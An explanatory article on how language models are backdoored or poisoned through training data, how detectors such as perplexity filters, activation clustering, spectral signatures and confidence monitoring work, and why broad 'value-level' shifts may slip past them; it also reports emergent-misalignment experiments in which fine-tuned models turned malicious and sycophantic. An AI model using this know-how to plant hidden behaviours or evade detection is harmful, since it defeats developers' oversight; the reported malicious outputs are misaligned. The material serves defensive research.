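# Value-level steering of AI systems and conventional data poisoning: how they differ and why detectors may miss the first

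## What is data poisoning, and what is value-level steering?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers first demonstrated it in the 2000s against security software such as spam filters, and it has since become a concern for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Its best-known form plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or image. Newer research examines how certain training data, or certain patterns in users' ratings, can shift a model's general tendencies, so that it flatters people more, turns malicious, or favours some country or company across all sorts of conversations. Much of the data responsible looks harmless when examined one item at a time. The field has no settled name for this kind of shift, so "value-level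 steering" is a working label.

### How a language model learns, and where outsiders get in

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody can read all of the training text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

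Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Chatbot developers use it to teach a model how an assistant answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of fine-tuning a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses that people wrote. Other firms may then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. For example, an online shop for kitchen appliances might train a general-purpose model on several thousand past customer chats to make an assistant for its website.

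Preference tuning usually comes after the first round of fine-tuning. People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. In one common version, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the human ratings, and the chatbot learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

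Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data through the web. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An attacker doesn't have to own a site, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that third parties inject into web pages on a large scale. This text can influence a model only if it appears in the copy of the page that a crawler saves and then passes the developer's quality filters. Those filters remove a good deal of junk for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so text planted online may never reach a model.

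*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that a stranger can attack pretraining by putting text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access to some part of the training or deployment pipeline. That is fair for an attacker who wants to insert hand-picked examples, but it understates how many people already have a little access. Developers may recruit large numbers of people to write example answers or compare outputs, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Users also contribute. OpenAI disclosed that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated in March 2026, ChatGPT is also trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. That default doesn't apply to the company's business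 and education plans or its API, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. One user's click presumably has very little effect, but many clicks that lean the same way could have a larger one, whether or not anybody coordinated them.

### The standard kinds of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025), NIST's current edition, define poisoning as any attack on the training stage. In data poisoning, an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting examples or by modifying existing ones. Tampering with the model's parameters is classed separately as model poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted, malicious samples to manipulate the model. Both definitions require someone to act on purpose, so accidents do not count.

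These attacks are usually classified by what they do to the finished model. An availability attack makes a model less accurate or less useful in general. The earliest poisoning attacks were of this kind. In one from 2008, researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages padded with many words that also occur in legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail as well. A similar attack on the shop's assistant would make it muddle prices, delivery dates and refund rules. The shop would probably notice, because the attack would lower the accuracy scores that developers already watch.

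Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. The shop's assistant might give the wrong warranty period for one particular kettle and handle everything else correctly. Some researchers have extended this to whole subgroups of inputs, such as all those that share certain features, while leaving performance on the rest intact.

Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The standard example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues built in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and changed the labels on those images, so that the resulting classifier put any image bearing the patch into the attackers' chosen category. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in their review of older attacks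 in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They add that backdoors leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. So the shop's assistant could be courteous to thousands of customers and insult only those whose message contains a certain code word. Routine testing would not reveal this unless a tester happened to type the word, which is why many backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger or look for the unusual cluster of training examples that taught it.

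A backdoor attacker has to plant the association during training and then get the trigger into the input when the system is in use, because the backdoor has no effect without it. In NIST's analysis of predictive systems, such as image classifiers, backdoor attacks are the only ones that need control of the data at both stages.

A general slant fits awkwardly into this scheme. If an attacker caused it, it falls under NIST's broad heading of "integrity violation", which covers any attack that shifts a system's outputs towards the attacker's objective. But a slant on every topic in an otherwise competent model matches none of the specific kinds of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted and backdoor poisoning as acting on a small set of target samples. Availability poisoning acts on everything, but it degrades the model's performance.

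The closest older work to value-level steering is probably on what Zhao and colleagues call fairness attacks, which skew a classifier's decisions against some group of people. Solans and colleagues, for example, designed poisoned data that widened the disparities between demographic groups. The resulting bias affects many decisions and needs no trigger. But a classifier makes one kind of decision repeatedly, such as whether to approve a loan, while a language model produces advice, code, jokes and summaries, and a slant can affect all of them.

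### Dispositions, and what it means to steer them

A disposition is a tendency that shows across many unrelated prompts. For example, a model disposed to flattery praises a poor business plan, a weak poem and a mistaken proof. Malice and partiality to a country are also dispositions. A single wrong belief is not a disposition, even if the model repeats it firmly, and neither is ignorance. The shop's assistant may have accurate information about every brand of oven in the catalogue and still recommend the same supplier each time a customer asks for advice. Here, a model's "values" is shorthand for such patterns in its output, whether or not the model believes or wants anything.

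Value-level steering is pressure through data or feedback that broadly shifts a model's dispositions. The pressure may be deliberate or unintended. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't need a trigger, although a steered model can have a backdoor as well. The definition excludes instructions given at the time of use. If a shop told its assistant, in the standing instructions that precede every chat, to push one supplier, the effect would end when the shop deleted the line, whereas a shift that comes from training stays in the model. Interpretability researchers also use "steering" in an unrelated sense, to mean strengthening or weakening part of a model's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes text.

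Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give one of the cleaner laboratory examples in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a model to favour the United Kingdom, had it write brief answers to everyday prompts, and filtered out every answer that touched on the country. The remaining answers look ordinary. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, and another explains an API as "a software intermediary". They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them 50 variants of a question about their favourite thing. These models tended to name the UK, while models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did.

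The experiment is a limited example of a broad shift. Naming a favourite when asked is a much weaker measure of a disposition than slanting every answer. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased source, which a real attacker could seldom arrange. The strength of the effect also varied widely. When the team repeated the exercise with Ronald Reagan as the favourite, the success rate was 96 per cent for Qwen3-14B but only 6 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. The experiment does establish that a preference can pass into a model through examples that never mention the object of that preference.

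The shop's version could come about in two ways. Someone with an interest in the supplier might tamper with the chats the shop used for fine-tuning. Or, without anyone doing anything wrong, the chats might date from a period when sales staff earned a commission on that supplier's ovens, and the model would learn to favor those ovens as it learned about the products. Each chat would be polite and accurate. The resulting assistant could be much the same in both cases, but only the first would count as data poisoning.

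Something like the innocent version has already happened with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's early assessment of its April 2025 update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may together have made the model more sycophantic. One of these changes was a signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, but the assessment does not isolate how much those ratings contributed. No account of the episode involves an attacker.

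### Names for the same thing

The literature has several overlapping names for this subject because different groups came to it from different directions. Draganov and colleagues use "sentiment steering" when the aim is to make a model like or dislike something. The term doesn't specify whether a trigger is involved. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, applies it to a model whose tone turns sharply negative only when a trigger is present. In one variant, the trigger is a famous person's name. Draganov and colleagues also use "generalisation-based attacks" for methods that exploit how a model extends what it learned from narrow or innocuous-looking data to other situations. This is close to value-level steering, but the word "attack" excludes the commission-driven sales chats.

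Some other terms come from the idea that a model plays characters. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, and fine-tuning on harmful data may then push the Assistant towards a darker character. On this view, value-level steering is a persona shift. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona generalization" for any case in which fine-tuning in one domain changes behaviour in others. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to broad harmful behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to particular patterns in a model's activations. The persona terms are useful, but they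 imply an explanation that may not hold for every shift. For example, a model could probably develop a mild preference for one oven supplier without taking on a new character.

"Value drift" is the most neutral of the terms, but it suggests a change that happens by itself, so it poorly describes an operator planting a preference on purpose. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks a model's stances on contested subjects, such as abortion, through the stages after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers set the stances, and preference tuning on two popular public datasets barely changed them. This result is limited to those datasets, and OpenAI's experience with flattery suggests that other feedback can have a stronger effect.

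The table compares typical cases of conventional poisoning and value-level steering. Some real cases have features of both. For example, Draganov and colleagues also produced models that showed the planted preference only after a password.

| | Conventional data poisoning | Value-level steering |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | A specific planted behaviour or error, or a general loss of quality | A changed disposition, such as flattery, malice or partiality |
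| Scope | Chosen inputs or inputs with the trigger; everything, in an availability attack | Many unrelated prompts |
| Trigger | Essential to a backdoor; absent from availability and targeted attacks | Not needed |
| Look of each training item | Often odd or openly harmful (strange strings, wrong labels), though stealthy versions exist | Often harmless one by one; sometimes plainly bad, but on a narrow topic |
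| Effect on accuracy | Falls widely in an availability attack; little change on ordinary inputs with a backdoor | Need not fall, since a slanted answer can be factually correct |
| Attacker | Required by definition | Possible but not required |
| The shop's assistant | Insults customers who type a code word | Recommends the same supplier whenever it gives advice |

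## How does conventional poisoning work, and what do its detectors look for?

Every kind of data poisoning works through the ordinary training procedure. At each step, the algorithm measures how improbable the model rated the text that actually came next, an error called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The algorithm treats poisoned examples like any others, so an attacker who controls some of the training data can change the model's behavior without touching the model itself.

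### How repeated pairing installs a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's assistant to insult anyone who types a code word. The attacker slips a few hundred chats into its fine-tuning data, each with the code word in the customer's message and an insult in the reply. At first the model gives the insult a very low probability, so these chats produce a large loss and a strong correction. That correction could make the assistant ruder to everybody, but the data also contains thousands of similar questions with polite answers. General rudeness would raise the loss on those chats, so their corrections push it back down. Linking the insult to the code word doesn't raise their loss, because the word never appears in them. After enough repetitions, the model learns to insult customers who type the code word and to stay polite otherwise.

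A poisoned model can misclassify most inputs that carry the attackers' mark and still perform normally on the rest. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 images with a small mark and a false label to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. The resulting classifier put close to 90 per cent of marked test images into the attackers' category. On ordinary test images it was 92 to 93 per cent accurate, the same as a classifier trained on clean data.

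Repetition matters as much as the pairing. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10,000-example training set in which 10 per cent of the examples end in the same planted output. Three passes through the data expose the model to that output 3,000 times and to each clean answer three times, so it comes close to memorising the planted text.

### How corrupted labels lower accuracy

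An availability attack uses no code word, so the damage isn't confined to messages that contain one. Suppose the attacker changes the delivery time from five days to ten in a quarter of the shop's chats about delivery. The customers' questions are no different in the false chats, so the model can't use them to separate false answers from true ones. The loss on these questions is lowest when the model gives each answer about as often as it appears in the data, so the assistant will tell about one in four customers who ask about delivery to wait ten days.

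A classifier that reports only its most likely answer can tolerate more false labels, as long as true labels outnumber them around each input. It starts to fail where false labels cluster on similar inputs and outnumber the true ones. The 2008 attack on a spam filter worked in a related way, by teaching the filter that everyday words were signs of spam.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining usually measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, even that share is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. In 2025, a team from Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute tested this belief.

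In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

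To test whether the backdoor worked, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of the output with and without it. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, so random tokens score higher than fluent prose. An increase of 50 already means noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in every model size by the end of training, but with 100, no model reliably acquired the backdoor. The 250 documents worked even though their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model to 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

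Two further experiments suggested that the number of poisoned examples was the main factor. In the first, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the prompt had no trigger or contained only a similar phrase.

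The main experiment tested only three doses, so it can place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents but no more precisely. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, gibberish sets in after the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models have processed somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, and rather later in the 600-million-parameter model. So 250 is a dose that worked, and the minimum may differ a little between model sizes.

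The behaviour was also about as simple as a backdoor can be. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training, and that the pattern may not hold for such behaviours or for models above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later fine-tuning, but the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

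Even so, the finding is a problem for defenders who filter training data. A filter's detection rate is the fraction of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of clean examples it flags. The largest training set in the study held 260 billion tokens, or about 150 million documents if the clean ones were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly 1,700 tokens each. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would then flag about 1.5 million clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

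### Accuracy checks on held-out data

Developers already make the simplest check, which is to score the model on data it never trained on and compare the result with the score of an earlier model or of one trained without the suspect data. Some older defences apply the same idea to individual training examples and discard those that harm performance. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that these defences need so much retraining that they are impractical for large neural networks.

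The check assumes that poisoning visibly damages ordinary performance. Backdoors are designed to avoid such damage, and Tran and colleagues' clean and backdoored classifiers had identical scores. Backdoors also leave most measures of language models largely unchanged. *ToxScreen* compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data minus the poison, and their average accuracy over four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 per cent.

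Scores changed more on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They shifted by up to 10 per cent, falling when the backdoor disabled refusals and rising when it changed the tone of answers. The researchers propose such deviations as a warning sign of tampering. They may be right, but they could see the deviation only because they had a matched clean model, which their own scenario assumes the defender lacks.

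### Odd-word and perplexity filters

A rare or meaningless trigger word makes a sentence less fluent, which a second language model can measure as higher perplexity. For a text of m tokens, perplexity is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power 1/m. A perplexity filter computes this for each message and flags those far above the average for known clean text. ONION, a filter from 2020, deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity, and treats the word as a possible trigger if the sentence becomes much more fluent without it.

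Wang and colleagues tested the perplexity filter and ONION on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with three datasets and several types of trigger. With rare-word triggers on a set of common-sense questions, the perplexity filter caught every poisoned message, but it also flagged nearly 99 per cent of the clean ones. On ordinary chat data, it caught an average of 54 per cent of poisoned messages and falsely flagged 15 per cent of clean ones. ONION raised far fewer false alarms, but on average it caught between 4 and 20 per cent of poisoned messages, depending on the dataset.

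Those figures come from the developers of a competing detector, who counted a success for ONION only if removing the odd words turned the model's output from malicious to harmless. A defender who only wanted to flag odd messages for review might do better. ONION assumes that the trigger is out of place in otherwise normal text, so its low scores are less surprising when the trigger is a sentence structure or a literary style, which leaves no odd word to delete. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues report that a backdoor tied to emotional style also remained effective after word-level filtering and after a method that clusters the training samples.

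### Activation clustering

Other detectors examine how the trained model processes an example rather than its surface features. Gu and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier to label a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The classifier gives a genuine speed-limit sign the same label, but based on different features, and Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should appear in the model's activations.

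The method first trains a model on the untrusted data. It then runs every training example through the model, records the activations in the last hidden layer, and groups the examples by label. Within each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the examples into two clusters. K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspect. The most reliable test was to retrain without a cluster and see how the new model classified the examples in it. If the new model classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, their labels are probably false. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation. Clean labels tended to split roughly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas a poisoned label split into a large clean cluster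 and a small poisoned one.

On handwritten digits, detection accuracy was nearly 100 per cent whether 10, 15 or 33 per cent of a category was poisoned. The team also trained a classifier on film reviews, including positive reviews that ended in a nonsense signature and were labelled "negative". Clustering separated all of these. The suspect cluster held 479 reviews, compared with 4,798 in the other, and its most common words included "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative.

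These tests were fairly easy, however. The triggers were conspicuous and the doses of poison were high, partly because the team could not plant a backdoor in the road-sign classifier with 10 per cent poison or less. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (the 2021 survey) notes that clean and poisoned examples are hard to separate when the pattern is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the method could not tell clean image sets from sets that included backdoor examples because their scores overlapped too much. That study used backdoors that arise in models nobody poisoned, which is a harder test than the method was built for.

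The method assumes that the data have labels and that poisoned examples form a separate group, smaller than the clean one. The shop's chats have no labels to group by. A language model's possible outputs are also practically unlimited, which is one reason, according to Wang and colleagues, that classifier defences perform poorly on language models.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method also uses activations, but it produces one suspicion score per example instead of two clusters. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and, for each label, collects a vector of activations R(x) for every example x, usually from one of the later layers. Subtracting the label's average vector, R̄, leaves each example's deviation from what is typical for its label. The defender stacks these deviations as the rows of a matrix and computes its top right singular vector, v, the single direction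 along which the deviations vary most. The score of example i is the square of its deviation along that direction:

score(i) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples likely to be in the data, deletes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains from scratch.

The method works because a distinct minority increases the variance of the data in one direction. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, the average poisoned vector lies a distance Δ from the average clean one, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The gap between the two averages then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins them. If this increase is well above σ², the direction of greatest variance roughly follows that line, and scores along it separate the groups. Tran and colleagues proved that the separation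 is reliable when Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

This condition becomes harder to meet as the poison gets rarer. At a share of 5 per cent, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1 per cent, about 24σ. At 0.00016 per cent, the share in the 13-billion-parameter model, they would have to be over 1,900σ apart. Tran and colleagues note that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can succeed when the condition fails, but the proof gives little assurance that it will work on pretraining data.

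The method worked well on images. In one experiment, adding mislabelled plane images to the bird category raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Deleting the highest-scoring images often removed every poisoned one, and the retrained classifier mislabelled marked images at a rate within 1 per cent of a clean classifier's. The same calculation failed on the raw images, so the method needs the model's learned activations.

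The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, where every attack the researchers tried succeeded completely, even when only 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the trigger gives the poisoned examples a consistent shared feature. The poisoned examples must also be a minority, because subtracting the average would remove an influence present in every example.

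### Trigger reconstruction

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they can't use clustering or spectral scores. They can instead search for an input that activates the backdoor. *ToxScreen* tests this approach on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one.

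The simplest method in the benchmark is a token look-up. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary plus the planted trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. They also tried building a trigger step by step using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. These searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead converged on generic jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

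Jailbreaks also caused false hits in the look-up. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the unwanted answer, so the trigger's top rank there means little. In another, where the backdoor disabled refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. A statistic based on second derivatives reduced the problem. It measures how strongly the input is coupled to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers lowered this coupling much more than most jailbreak strings, and a cut-off on the statistic removed most false hits while keeping nearly all the planted triggers.

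The look-up result is probably the best case, because the researchers included the correct trigger among the candidates. In practice, a defender could try every single token in a vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, and triggers can be longer than two tokens. Some triggers have no fixed wording. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also fired on the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates up to 97 per cent, so the real trigger was closer to a concept than to a string. The approach works only if the trigger is short enough to enumerate or a gradient search can find it.

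Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, avoid the search. They train the suspect model on a new, artificial backdoor and compare its initial loss with that of a clean model. They treat an unusually low loss as evidence of tampering, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They call the method "knowledge-free". It requires no guess about the trigger, but it does require a clean model for comparison, which the defender in *ToxScreen* lacks.

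### Confidence monitoring at run time

Wang and colleagues' detector, ConfGuard, checks a model's output during generation. In normal text, the probability of the most likely next token drops wherever several continuations are reasonable. When a backdoor fires, the model produces a memorised output and that probability stays near 1, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock". ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, resets to zero whenever a token falls below that threshold, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten.

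In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the detector caught between 97 and 99 per cent of triggered outputs on average, with average false-alarm rates from under 2 to about 8 per cent, and it barely increased response time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average false-alarm rate reached 19 per cent for one dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on similar questions and was therefore confident about harmless answers too.

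These scores are much better than those of the older filters, but the attacks suited the method. In each experiment, 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, and every poisoned example led to the same fixed output, such as a command that downloads a malicious script. A backdoor that makes a model hostile, or makes it comply with whatever harmful request follows, produces different text each time, so the model has no single sequence to memorise. Rachapudi and colleagues similarly object that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several possible outputs. ConfGuard's near-perfect scores are therefore compatible with the patchy results in *ToxScreen*. Detection on language models now works well for a fixed output, or for a short trigger in a model that resists jailbreaks, but no method in *ToxScreen* reliably exposed every backdoor.

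### What the detectors take for granted

Most of these methods depend on at least one of four assumptions, and a broad shift in a model's dispositions may satisfy none of them.

- A small minority of the examples carries the poison. Activation clustering needs the poisoned examples to be the smaller group, and spectral signatures need somebody to supply an upper limit on their number.
- There is a trigger to recover. Token look-ups and gradient searches have no target without one. ConfGuard can do without knowing the trigger, but it still needs the fixed output that the trigger sets off.
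- Poisoning causes a visible loss of accuracy. A defender who relies on this needs a benchmark that covers the damaged ability, and a sound model for comparison.
- Poisoned items are suspicious on their own. Word and perplexity filters judge one text at a time, as does a person who reads through the data, and a fluent text with a correct answer gives neither of them anything to flag.

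## Can narrow training data change a model's values broadly?

In laboratory experiments, it can. Researchers have fine-tuned chatbots on a few thousand bad answers about one subject, or on as few as 50 one-sided answers, and the models' answers on unrelated subjects changed. The size of the change varies widely with the model and the form of the data, and some kinds of data have had almost no broad effect.

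### The insecure-code finding

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming, even ones as open as "I am bored". The team named the effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as an accident.

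Every example in Betley's dataset was flawed, whereas the shop's poisoned chats sat among thousands of polite ones. Training on Betley's dataset therefore did nothing to discourage a wider change. This made it possible for the model to get worse in general, and the leading explanation for why it did is a persona shift.

### Bad advice on eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI team tested whether the effect was limited to code. They chose eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer.

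For example, one driver asks about dashboard lights that flicker after the car has stood overnight. The correct answer is that the battery, alternator or wiring may be failing and a mechanic should look at it soon. The obviously wrong answer is that the flicker is a minor annoyance. The subtly wrong answer is that condensation on the gauges is causing it and it can wait until the next routine service. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each dataset, and on secure and insecure code, and ran each version three times.

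They then asked every model 44 questions from Betley's study. Ten were about health, and others ranged from quick ways to make money to what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model, also GPT-4o, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on a rubric for "evil". The misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. The team defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power alone didn't count. They replaced incoherent answers with new ones, and they read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

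Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which the model was asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on wrong car advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

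The correct-answer controls matter because fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. Here the benign datasets had the same questions, writer and size as the bad ones, so the difference must come from the wrong answers. The health result is weaker evidence of a broad change than the car-advice result, because a model trained on bad health advice would naturally do badly on the ten health questions.

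Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the rubric excluded as incoherent. But subtle errors were at least about as harmful, and a person skimming the data would be more likely to miss them. Someone who knew about cars could still catch them, because the answers are false.

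Training on insecure code had a weaker effect than training on bad advice. The researchers attributed this to the different way they had produced the code data and to the code-trained models often answering unrelated questions with code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned. Misaligned answers from code-trained models were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those from advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice.

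Safety training offered no real protection in these experiments. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only model scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of faults in a few narrow areas.

### Rewards for wrong answers

In those experiments, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers because the researchers told it to be wrong, and thousands of such answers may carry traces of a bad character that fine-tuning copies. The team therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it on code, health, law and car maintenance. The grader, a prompted version of OpenAI's o1, gave high scores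 to inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. In the control runs, it gave high scores to good answers.

The ordinary model and the helpful-only model both started with a misalignment score of zero. As they learned to please the bad grader, their scores rose, reaching significant levels in many of the subjects. Models trained with the good grader never became misaligned. The helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training seems to have helped. The paper concludes that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it in some way.

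The experiment was messier than the supervised ones. The models became more incoherent as training continued, so the team reported the last saved version of each that stayed within their limits on incoherence (5 per cent on a strict measure and 15 per cent on a looser one). The scores therefore depend partly on when each model exceeded those limits. In one run, the grader rewarded o3-mini for bad health advice, but the model never learned to earn high scores and never became misaligned.

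Still, a developer could cause this by accident with a badly designed grader. Rewarding answers that only look correct, in a subject where nobody checks them closely, would be a milder version of the experiment.

### How much bad data it takes

Real training sets usually contain good examples too. To see how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment, the OpenAI team kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared at 25 per cent, or 1,500 examples. With insecure code, it took 75 per cent, or 4,500 examples, and the effect was mild. As the share of insecure code rose, the model's tendency to write vulnerable code increased slightly before its answers on other subjects got worse.

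These are much larger shares than Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoors. Pretraining and fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, but the gap makes sense, because the good answers in these mixtures counteract the bad ones, while little in the training data counteracts a backdoor. The OpenAI team warns that 25 per cent is not a lower bound, since earlier poisoning research changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

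An outsider would find it difficult to supply a quarter of a company's fine-tuning data, but someone who controls the whole dataset, such as a customer of a service that fine-tunes models on uploaded files, could do it easily. A company could also reach that share by accident if it bought or generated a large batch of poor answers.

### Data that had little or no broad effect

Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from text that a model generated for the experiments. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, including vulnerable functions from public software, poor answers to mathematics problems, and a collection of broken or rule-breaking questions and answers. Some of these models gave misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps, but they also became incoherent, and training on the bad datasets gave only slightly worse results than training on comparable good ones.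 Once the researchers excluded models above their incoherence limits, misalignment fell below 1 per cent for every dataset.

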